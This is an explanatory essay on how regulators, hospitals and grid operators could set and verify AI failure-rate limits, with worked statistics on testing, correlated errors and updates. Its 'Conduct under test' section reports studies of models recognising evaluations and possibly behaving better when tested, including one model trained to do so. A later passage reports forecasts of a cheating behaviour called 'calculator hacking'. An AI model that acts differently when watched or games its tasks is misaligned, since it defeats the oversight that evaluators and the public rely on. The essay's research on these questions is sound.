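Developers' thresholds are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a terrorist using a model to make a weapon, but a hospital needs to know how often the model will get a dose wrong. A model that can't help someone make a weapon could still confuse milligrams with micrograms, and testing its knowledge of weapons would not reveal this. The code of practice states that its safety chapter covers models, not AI systems, although a company assessing a model should consider how others may build it into software.

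Suppose a grid operator wants a model to recommend which power lines to switch off during storms. The developer has shown that the model can't help anyone attack a grid, so it passes the cyber threshold. But 1 in 500 of its recommendations is wrong. It makes 2,000 a year, the control-room staff catch 90% of the wrong ones, and 1 in 20 of those they miss causes a major blackout:

2,000 × 1/500 × 0.1 × 1/20 = 0.02 blackouts a year, or one in 50 years

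If the operator can tolerate only one in 1,000 years, the model makes 20 times too many errors. It must be wrong at most once in 10,000 recommendations. The developer couldn't have calculated this limit alone, because it depends on how many recommendations the operator needs and how well its staff spot mistakes.

Improving a model can also bring it closer to a catastrophic-risk threshold. A newer model that understands grid software better may make fewer switching errors but also be more useful to an attacker. A grid operator might reasonably prefer it if the developer can control who else has access. A weaker model could need fewer precautions for public release but be useless in the control room.

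### Who should set the number?

The strongest argument for having regulators set risk thresholds is that the people who would be harmed didn't choose the developer and can't vote its managers out. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set them, because doing so means deciding how to value lives, future generations and scientific progress. Companies already make such decisions every time they release a model, usually without stating how much risk they have accepted.

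Developers know much more than regulators about their models and how people use them, but they also profit from releasing those models and can relax their own rules under competitive pressure. Semafor reported that Anthropic's new policy dropped a commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, so the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for such a change, since a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful competitor carries on. But the public bears the risk either way, which is a good reason for a regulator to set limits that apply to every company.

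Regulators could copy limits from other industries, but those limits vary enormously. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The size of a limit also depends on what it covers. US rocket regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, because the earlier limits added up to 90 in a million.

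The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, brought experts together to discuss thresholds at the AI Action Summit. Their summary, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports a warning that numbers can hide the value judgements behind them. A single number can also hide disagreement between experts. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and three experts estimate a model's risk at 1 in a million, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000. The middle estimate is well within the limit, but the average, about 1 in 5,800, is over it. A company that reports only the middle estimate could pass because of how it combined the answers, so it should have to publish all three.

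Some participants at the summit doubted that limits like those in aviation and nuclear power could work for AI, because it changes quickly and has many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Both points have some merit. Risk estimates are poorest for catastrophic misuse, so a number there should lead to closer review, never to automatic approval. A numerical limit is practical for a defined job in a hospital or control room.

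For those roles, the health or energy regulator should decide how much harm is tolerable, since it makes that decision on behalf of the public. The hospital or grid operator should supply the number of tasks and the share of errors its staff catch. The permitted failure rate can be calculated from the harm limit and these two figures. The developer should have to show that its system meets that rate, and someone independent should check the evidence.

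## How can a low failure rate be shown before deployment?

The most direct way for a developer to show that a system meets its permitted failure rate is to run it on realistic cases and count the failures. This works well for a limit of 1 in 100, but a limit of 1 in a million requires more tests than most developers have the resources to run and check. Nobody could run enough tests to show that a system meets the even lower limits used in aircraft design.

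### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets through n tests without failing. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor can rule out any failure rate so high that a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below p, a developer therefore needs about 3/p tests without a failure.

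| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time to collect them in the role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | |
| 1 in 10,000 (the grid operator's limit) | 30,000 | 15 years at 2,000 recommendations a year |
| 1 in 500,000 (the pharmacy's limit without a recheck) | 1.5 million | 15 years at 100,000 orders a year |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years |

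The hospital could avoid a 15-year wait by running old orders through the system, using a year's worth from each of 15 similar hospitals. But someone would have to know the correct dose for every order.

Any failure raises the number of tests required. With one failure in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. A system's failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of completing the required tests without a failure. That chance is only 22% for a system at half the limit and 74% for one at a tenth of it. A developer whose system fails may be tempted to make a small change and try again. Ten attempts would give a system exactly at the limit a 40% chance of passing at least once, so the assessor should fix the number of tests and attempts beforehand.

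The rule assumes that the tests resemble the work. System A handled 200,000 pharmacy orders without a failure, so its failure rate on similar orders is probably below 1 in 67,000, but this does not show that it can handle the new infusion pumps. A developer also cannot run the same 1,000 orders 1,500 times and claim 1.5 million tests, because a system that handles an order correctly once will probably do so again.

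Test results also depend on how well the assessor identifies failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) contrasts a coin toss, whose outcome anyone can see, with a language model's answer, for which the assessor must decide what counts as a failure and how to detect one. If the assessor misses half of the failures, n tests with no recorded failures show only that the failure rate is below about 6/n.

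### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

In 2016, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet.

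By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven almost exactly the first of these distances, but only because the company had already put them on public roads. Measuring the rate of more common outcomes takes much less driving. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a fleet is no worse. An assessor who takes this shortcut has to assume that a fleet with fewer serious crashes also has fewer fatal ones.

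Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in 1993 that nobody can measure the failure rates required of life-critical software. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, a test would take 34 years to show a rate of one failure per billion hours. Combining several less reliable programs doesn't avoid the problem. Two programs that each fail in 1 hour out of 30,000 would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours if their failures were independent. But to check that independence, engineers would have to count joint failures, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

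In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument about how much confidence failure-free operation justifies. Suppose an assessor initially treats every value of a program's failure rate λ as equally plausible, and the program then runs for t hours without failing. The probability density of λ becomes t × e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), which averages to one half over that density. A year without failure therefore justifies only a 50% chance of another. An assessor who wants to claim a rate of one failure in a billion hours must have had very strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

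### Adding other evidence

Grounds for expecting a low failure rate may include how the developer built the system, the record of a similar product, or a supervised trial in which the assessor counts the errors that supervisors corrected. The assessor can combine this prior evidence with test results using Bayesian statistics. The assessor uses the prior evidence to assign probabilities to the possible failure rates, then updates them according to how well each rate predicts the test results.

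Suppose engineers who have examined a new pharmacy system are 90% confident that it is sound and makes one error in 10 million orders. If it is not sound, it has a hidden fault and makes one error in 10,000. The hospital runs 30,000 test orders without an error. A faulty system would do this only 5% of the time, so the probability of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.55%. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 1.5 million, well within the limit of 1 in 500,000. The rule of three would have required 50 times as many tests.

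The conclusion depends mostly on the engineers' confidence. If they should have been only 50% confident, the same clean result leaves a 4.8% probability of a fault and an expected failure rate of about 1 in 206,000, which is over the limit. To determine which confidence figure is right, the hospital would have to know how often systems that these engineers considered sound turned out to be faulty. The hospital can't get this from the 30,000 orders, and for a new kind of AI system there may be no such record.

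A developer can also divide the claim into parts that are easier to test. Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the pharmacy it might go as follows:

1. The AI system makes at most one error in 5,000 orders. Testing this takes 15,000 orders without an error.
2. A separate program that blocks doses outside a safe range misses at most 1 in 100 of those errors. Testing this takes 300 wrong doses, all of which it must block.
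3. The two together let through at most one wrong dose in 500,000 orders (5,000 × 100).

This takes 15,300 tests instead of 1.5 million. The smaller number is enough only if the 300 wrong doses are typical of the AI system's real mistakes. If the developer makes them up by moving decimal points, the program may block all of them and still miss the system's actual errors, which could be plausible doses of the wrong drug. Each of the first two steps has a 5% chance of passing a component that is exactly at its limit, so confidence in the conclusion is closer to 90% than 95%.

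The argument in a safety case may be wrong, and when the required failure rate is very low, this can matter more than everything else. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the safety case contains a serious mistake, and that the true failure rate would then be 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected failure rate, which is five times the pharmacy's limit, no matter how low the rate estimated in the safety case. An independent reviewer who looks for mistakes in the argument may therefore do more good than another 10,000 tests.

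### How reliable are current AI agents?

Most published tests of AI agents report the share of tasks an agent completes on one attempt. Rabanser and colleagues used twelve measures in four groups and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

| Group | What the measures cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
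| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes in data format and rewording of the instructions | Most models coped well with faults and new formats; the effect of rewording varied widely |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both | Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better; on general research tasks it was no better at separating successes from failures |
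| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to a failure rate. For each task, it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds or fails in all five runs scores 1, while one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore differ greatly. One may solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, so a company could give it only those tasks. The other may solve each task 60% of the time, so no task is safe to give it. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the random variation in answers where the models allowed it, but outcomes still differed between runs. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

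A hospital would also want the system to flag the orders it is likely to get wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated system may not do this. If it reports 90% confidence on every order and gets 90% of them right, a pharmacist can't use its confidence to decide which orders to check.

The study used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and a language model judged the safety violations. Marking errors also affected earlier results. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the customer service test's original 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were noticeably more accurate and better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, since a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident.

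### From one success to thousands

A system that succeeds at most individual tasks can still be very unlikely to complete a working day without a failure. If each task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ.

| Success rate per task | 10 in a row | 100 in a row | 1,000 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
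| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that completes 99% of tasks will almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 tasks. If failures cluster, long runs without a failure will be more common than the table suggests.

The same problem affects time horizons, a popular way of summarising what AI systems can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person takes, before a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours, and its chance of failing is the same in every minute of work. Its 80% horizon is then 3.2 hours, and its 99.99% horizon is about five seconds.

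The five-second figure is uncertain because it assumes a constant chance of failure, which may be wrong. A different curve through the same 50% point could put the 99.99% horizon at several minutes. The tests used to measure the horizon include too few short tasks to determine which curve is right. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 short tasks would take about 30,000 of them without a failure. A long horizon is therefore almost no evidence about how often a model fails at easy work, though it is good evidence that the model can do difficult work.

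### Levy and Perl's certificate

If ordinary testing takes too long, a statistical model may allow an assessor to estimate a rare failure from a smaller sample. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose a certificate for AI systems based on such a model. They separate the decision about how much risk is acceptable from the technical question of whether a system meets the limit:

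- **Stage one.** A public authority fixes the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must work.
- **Stage two.** The developer estimates the failure rate within those conditions. The system passes if the upper bound on the estimate is no higher than δ.

Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The authority sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours, or 10 in 10 billion, and divides it between sensor noise, glare and a scratched lens, weighting each by how often it occurs. In one split with assumed figures, noise is always present and might be allowed 5 failures in 10 billion hours. Glare is present 5% of the time and could be allowed 80 failures in 10 billion hours of glare. A scratched lens is present 1% of the time and could be allowed 100 failures in 10 billion hours of driving with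 the scratch. Weighted by exposure, the three rates add up to the limit of 10 in 10 billion (5 + 4 + 1).

The developer then takes photographs in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many altered copies of each, for instance with added glare. For every copy, they record the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If the scores for a photograph's copies follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), their average and spread are enough to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. If they don't, the developer can try a mathematical transformation to bring them closer to normal. They then average the estimates for all the photographs and add a margin of error.

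Suppose that over 1,000 copies of the photograph, the confidence in "no pedestrian" averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the car fails to brake if the confidence reaches 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution exceeds it about once in a billion times. The developer has apparently shown an extremely low failure rate for that photograph with only 1,000 copies.

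The result depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no data. Suppose 1 in 10,000 altered copies has a pattern of glare that hides the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 would contain no such copy 90% of the time. The scores in that sample could look normal, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

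Levy and Perl's test would also need too many photographs to certify the limit in their own example. Its margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(100) ÷ (2t²) photographs for a margin of t at 99% confidence. A margin of one in a billion therefore requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, which a computer would take 73 years to process at a billion a second. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the number in advance, and they concede that the inequality is very conservative.

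The example also sets a limit per hour, while the test estimates failures per image. At 30 images a second, a car processes 108,000 an hour, so the developer needs a model of how misread images lead to missed braking. Because the test starts from photographs that the network reads correctly, it leaves out pedestrians that the network misses without added glare.

The evidence for the method comes from easier problems. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about 300 neurons each, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. With language models, random typing errors often produce scores that aren't normally distributed even after the transformation. In one such case, the method's estimate was that 94.44% of answers would survive the errors, and the true figure was 94.61%. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is small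 enough for comparing two models, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

The braking case is a proof of concept with no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and conditions outside the approved range, and require a new test after any material update. The first stage of their proposal is stronger, because a public limit and a defined range of conditions would be useful whichever test the developer used. For the second stage, a limit of 1 in 1,000 is more realistic than 1 in a billion.

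### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Other researchers try to reduce the number of tests by looking for failures where they are most common. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that random testing takes around 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%. They tested three small language models on school maths problems in which the names and numbers varied, and found that the failures clustered. In one type of problem, about 82% of one model's errors occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7.

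An assessor can test such cases more heavily and then correct for having done so. Suppose 1% of a pharmacy's orders are for newborns, and the system gets 1 in 100 of those wrong but makes no other errors. A random sample of 1,000 orders would contain about ten for newborns and probably no errors. If half of the sample is newborn orders instead, the assessor should find about five errors. Newborn orders are 50 times as common in this sample as in real life, so she counts each error as 1/50 of an error. Five errors then count as 0.1 in 1,000 orders, which is the correct overall rate of 1 in 10,000.

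With an automated version of this method, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. They could also distinguish models with similar ordinary scores. On one type of problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. But the method has to find some failures before it can concentrate on them, and the study left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to measure, which are the combinations that would matter most for a pharmacy.

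A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so even a single question can produce a rare failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single attempt, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was repeated 10,000 times. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer faster, the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make such answers more frequent, then corrected the estimate for the alteration. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital buying a commercial product won't have.

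Rewording a request could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about what happens when thousands of people ask in their own words.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method works towards rare events in steps. For example, it might keep the worst tenth of the answers, try variations on the prompts that produced them, and keep the worst tenth again. After three such steps, it reaches events with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output with as few as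 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour would be in real use. The method is better suited to comparing two models than to checking one against a legal limit.

A third approach extrapolates from the worst cases in a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, then plotted the ten highest probabilities on a scale where the extremes tend to follow a straight line. Extending the line forecasts the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

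If a hospital could forecast failure rates equally well, a forecast of 1 in 500,000 could still mean a true rate anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5 million, and about one forecast in seven would be off by even more. The hospital should therefore want a forecast far below the highest failure rate it will accept. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the first ones, but attackers adapt and a hospital's patients change.

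OpenAI has forecast how often its new models would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, had the new model write its own, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and real conversations look less like one.

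In their largest error for GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of a form of cheating that they call calculator hacking, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software tools and the real ones, which better engineering might reduce. On average, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, but it was usually more accurate where the rate had changed by at least half.

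A hospital could do something similar by running last year's orders through a new system before connecting it to the pharmacy. It would need a lot of orders, because the OpenAI team's threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000, which is 15 times the pharmacy's limit. Including more of the orders most likely to cause errors would reduce the number needed, but the hospital would still have to assume that next year's drugs, pumps and patients will be like last year's.

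## Where does the comparison with a human worker break down?

A hospital hires a new pharmacist on the basis of a degree, a licensing exam and a few references, without requiring 1.5 million test orders, because long experience with pharmacists has shown what these usually predict. Hospitals have little such experience with AI systems, and some of what they know about people doesn't apply to software. A few differences between AI systems and people make the AI easier to judge, but more make it harder.

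### What an exam score predicts

An exam tests only a small sample of the skills a job needs. A written question about headaches can't show whether a doctor will notice that a patient has left something out. Examiners can accept this because people who have the tested skills tend to have the untested ones too. Someone who knows which headaches are dangerous, for example, has usually spent years talking to patients. This pattern comes from human candidates, so evaluators need to check whether it also holds for a language model.

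*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant played the patient in a scenario that doctors had written, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

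Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

Information got lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. People then had to choose among the models' suggestions, only 34% of which were correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a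 dark room.

The models' scores on licensing-exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the real participants' results.

The study is limited because its models are now old, its participants weren't ill, and no group talked to a doctor, who might also have struggled with patients who left things out. A newer model that asks more questions could do much better, but a hospital couldn't tell that from the model's exam score and would need a trial with real users.

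Small changes to a question can also affect a model more than a person. A child who can solve a problem containing 3/7 can almost always solve it with 2/7, but in the school maths study described earlier, most of one model's errors on one type of problem involved 2/7. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), which restructured and modified official exam questions, warns that written exams cover only a small part of medical competence and that high scores don't show that models are ready to replace clinicians.

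### Conduct under test

A driving test is useful even though learners are on their best behaviour in front of an examiner, because few people can fake good driving for long and their habits tend to last. It is harder to predict a language model's later behaviour from a test, because models can often distinguish tests from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use (413 were from tests and 333 from real use). A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*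 (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones.

These results show that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unasked or that it then behaves differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that one group of researchers altered models' internal awareness of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Another group added statements about being tested to the written reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Even so, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue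 an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Suppose a system completes 30,000 test orders without breaking a rule, but recognises 80% of them as tests. Only the other 6,000 are good evidence about real use. By the rule of three, they show that it breaks a rule less than once in 2,000 orders, whereas counting all 30,000 would have given a limit of once in 10,000. The assessor can't easily make this correction, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

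An AI system's ability to recognise a test matters much more for judging its conduct than its skill. System A, the pharmacy software that misreads orders from one brand of infusion pump, would misread them in a test whether or not it recognised the test. But passing a test is weaker evidence that an agent won't break a rule to finish a task, because the agent may follow the rule only when it recognises that it is being tested.

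An employer can't disguise a job interview, but a hospital can try to disguise a test of an AI system, for example by replaying real orders. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote a conversation's earlier replies affected how much the conversation looked like a test, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. A hospital should therefore prefer records without another model's text in them. In another experiment, researchers with access to a model's internal workings trained it to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This has no equivalent in hiring, though a hospital can't do it with most commercial AI products.

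### One mistake in a thousand copies

A mistake by one hospital's pharmacist rarely affects other hospitals, but if 1,000 hospitals run the same software, a single fault can affect all of them at once. This is a common-cause failure, as when two pilots fall ill after eating the same meal.

Suppose each pharmacist handles 100 orders a day and gets one order in 10,000 wrong, independently of the other pharmacists. The software makes no errors on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, an event such as a supplier changing the format of its drug labels triggers a hidden fault, and every copy of the software gets one order in ten wrong.

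| | 1,000 pharmacists | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per day | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Errors on an ordinary day | About 10 | 0 |
| Errors on the worst day of a year | About 20 | 0 in seven years out of ten, otherwise 10,000 |

Local doctors could probably treat 20 patients who got the wrong dose, but they could not treat 10,000, especially if it took a few hours for anyone to notice what the cases had in common.

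The fault also makes a good record misleading. The copies have about a 70% chance of getting through a year, or 36.5 million orders, without an error. An assessor who treated the orders as independent tests would then conclude that the error rate was below 1 in 12 million, when it is 1 in 10,000. Because all the copies face the same conditions on the same day, the year is closer to 365 independent tests than to 36.5 million. An error-free year shows only that the trigger probably occurs on fewer than one day in 120.

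People make shared mistakes too. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the idea that software is more reliable when separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million inputs.

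Of the 27 programs, 23 failed on fewer than 1 input in 1,000. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

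Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. Their original conclusion covered only one small program. They said that engineers can't assume the versions fail independently, but didn't claim that voting never works.

The experiment is good evidence that shared errors are not unique to AI, but it also shows how much different people's work varies. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and no single input made more than eight fail, whereas identical copies of one program would all have failed on the same inputs.

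### Do different models make different mistakes?

A buyer could try to get some of that variety by using several models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Among the 48 programs that passed the initial tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, using the wrong kind of circle in a geometry problem, appeared across different agents and programming languages.

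Voting still helped, although a majority vote of three programs can't correct a mistake that two of them share. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a vote of three failed on 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173 failures.

Different models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. Random choice is a lenient baseline, because tempting wrong answers attract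 people too. But the trend with accuracy is worrying, because a hospital that buys the two most accurate models may get two that fail on the same orders.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their combined vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If each model had been right 80% of the time (an assumed figure) and they had failed independently, the vote would have been right 99.6% of the time.

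A second model is worth having, but multiplying the two models' failure rates doesn't give the chance that both fail, just as it doesn't for an aircraft's backup components. If the second model also fails on half of the orders that the first gets wrong, it can catch at most the other half.

### Is an updated system the same candidate?

Software can change completely overnight under the same name. People change too, which is why pilots have repeated medical exams, but most of these changes are slow, and an employer can see that the same person came to work.

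It is sensible to treat a system as the same candidate as long as the evidence about it still applies. That evidence is about a particular combination of the model, its instructions, the tools and data it can use, and its settings. Two hospitals that give the same model different instructions therefore have two candidates, but a product that changes only its name is still the same candidate. If the model runs on a vendor's computers, the vendor could replace it without the hospital changing anything, so the contract should require notice and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

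Retesting an updated model can reuse earlier results. Suppose the old version handled 30,000 test orders correctly, and the new version gives the same answer to all but 60 of them. A pharmacist can check just those 60, and if the new answers are right, the new version has also handled all 30,000 orders correctly. This method fails if the developer used the same orders to tune the update, and it needs several runs if the model's answers vary between runs.

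Delaying an update to test it can also harm patients. If the update repairs a fault that causes one wrong dose a week, testing it for two weeks allows about two more wrong doses. A hospital can reasonably move quickly to install a narrow repair of a serious fault, and more slowly with a new model that is meant to bring general improvements.

An update can also correct every copy of an AI system at once. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes how an unoccupied Waymo car failed to stop at a flooded road on 20 April. Regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled cars, across two generations of the driving system, had the defect. All of them had an interim update by the end of that day, which is faster than any company could retrain that many human drivers.

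A fast correction doesn't always work. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because the software couldn't recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 after cars entered closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 such entries. Waymo had no final fix for these, so it kept the cars off freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports another recall, for cars failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals.

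### What is easier to learn about software

An assessor can give an AI system longer tests than any human applicant would sit through. A pharmacist checking 100 orders a day would need 300 days to work through 30,000 test orders, while a hospital could run them through an AI system overnight. The hospital could also test the system on rare and dangerous cases, such as an overdose in a newborn, without putting anyone at risk.

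Another advantage of an AI system is that an engineer can replay its decisions. After an error, the engineer can run the same order again with one detail changed, such as the unit or the brand of pump, and see whether the error disappears. A doctor before a tribunal can only report what they remember thinking, and self-interest may bias that memory. Replay is less exact if the system's answers vary at random, but the engineer can repeat the order a hundred times and count the errors.

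Software doesn't get tired. Suppose a pharmacist makes one error in 10,000 orders for the first two thirds of a night shift and three in 10,000 for the last third, an average of about 1.7. An AI system with a steady rate of 1.5 makes more errors than the pharmacist early in the shift, but half as many at the end and slightly fewer over the whole night. A comparison based on day shifts would miss this. The person who checks the system's work still gets tired, so the hospital may gain less than you would expect from the software's error rate alone.

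### Who answers for an AI system's conduct?

A worker who breaks the rules can lose their job, their reputation and sometimes their freedom. None of these threats works on software, so the incentives have to apply to the companies that build and run it. An incident in Australia in 2026 is an example of what this can look like in practice.

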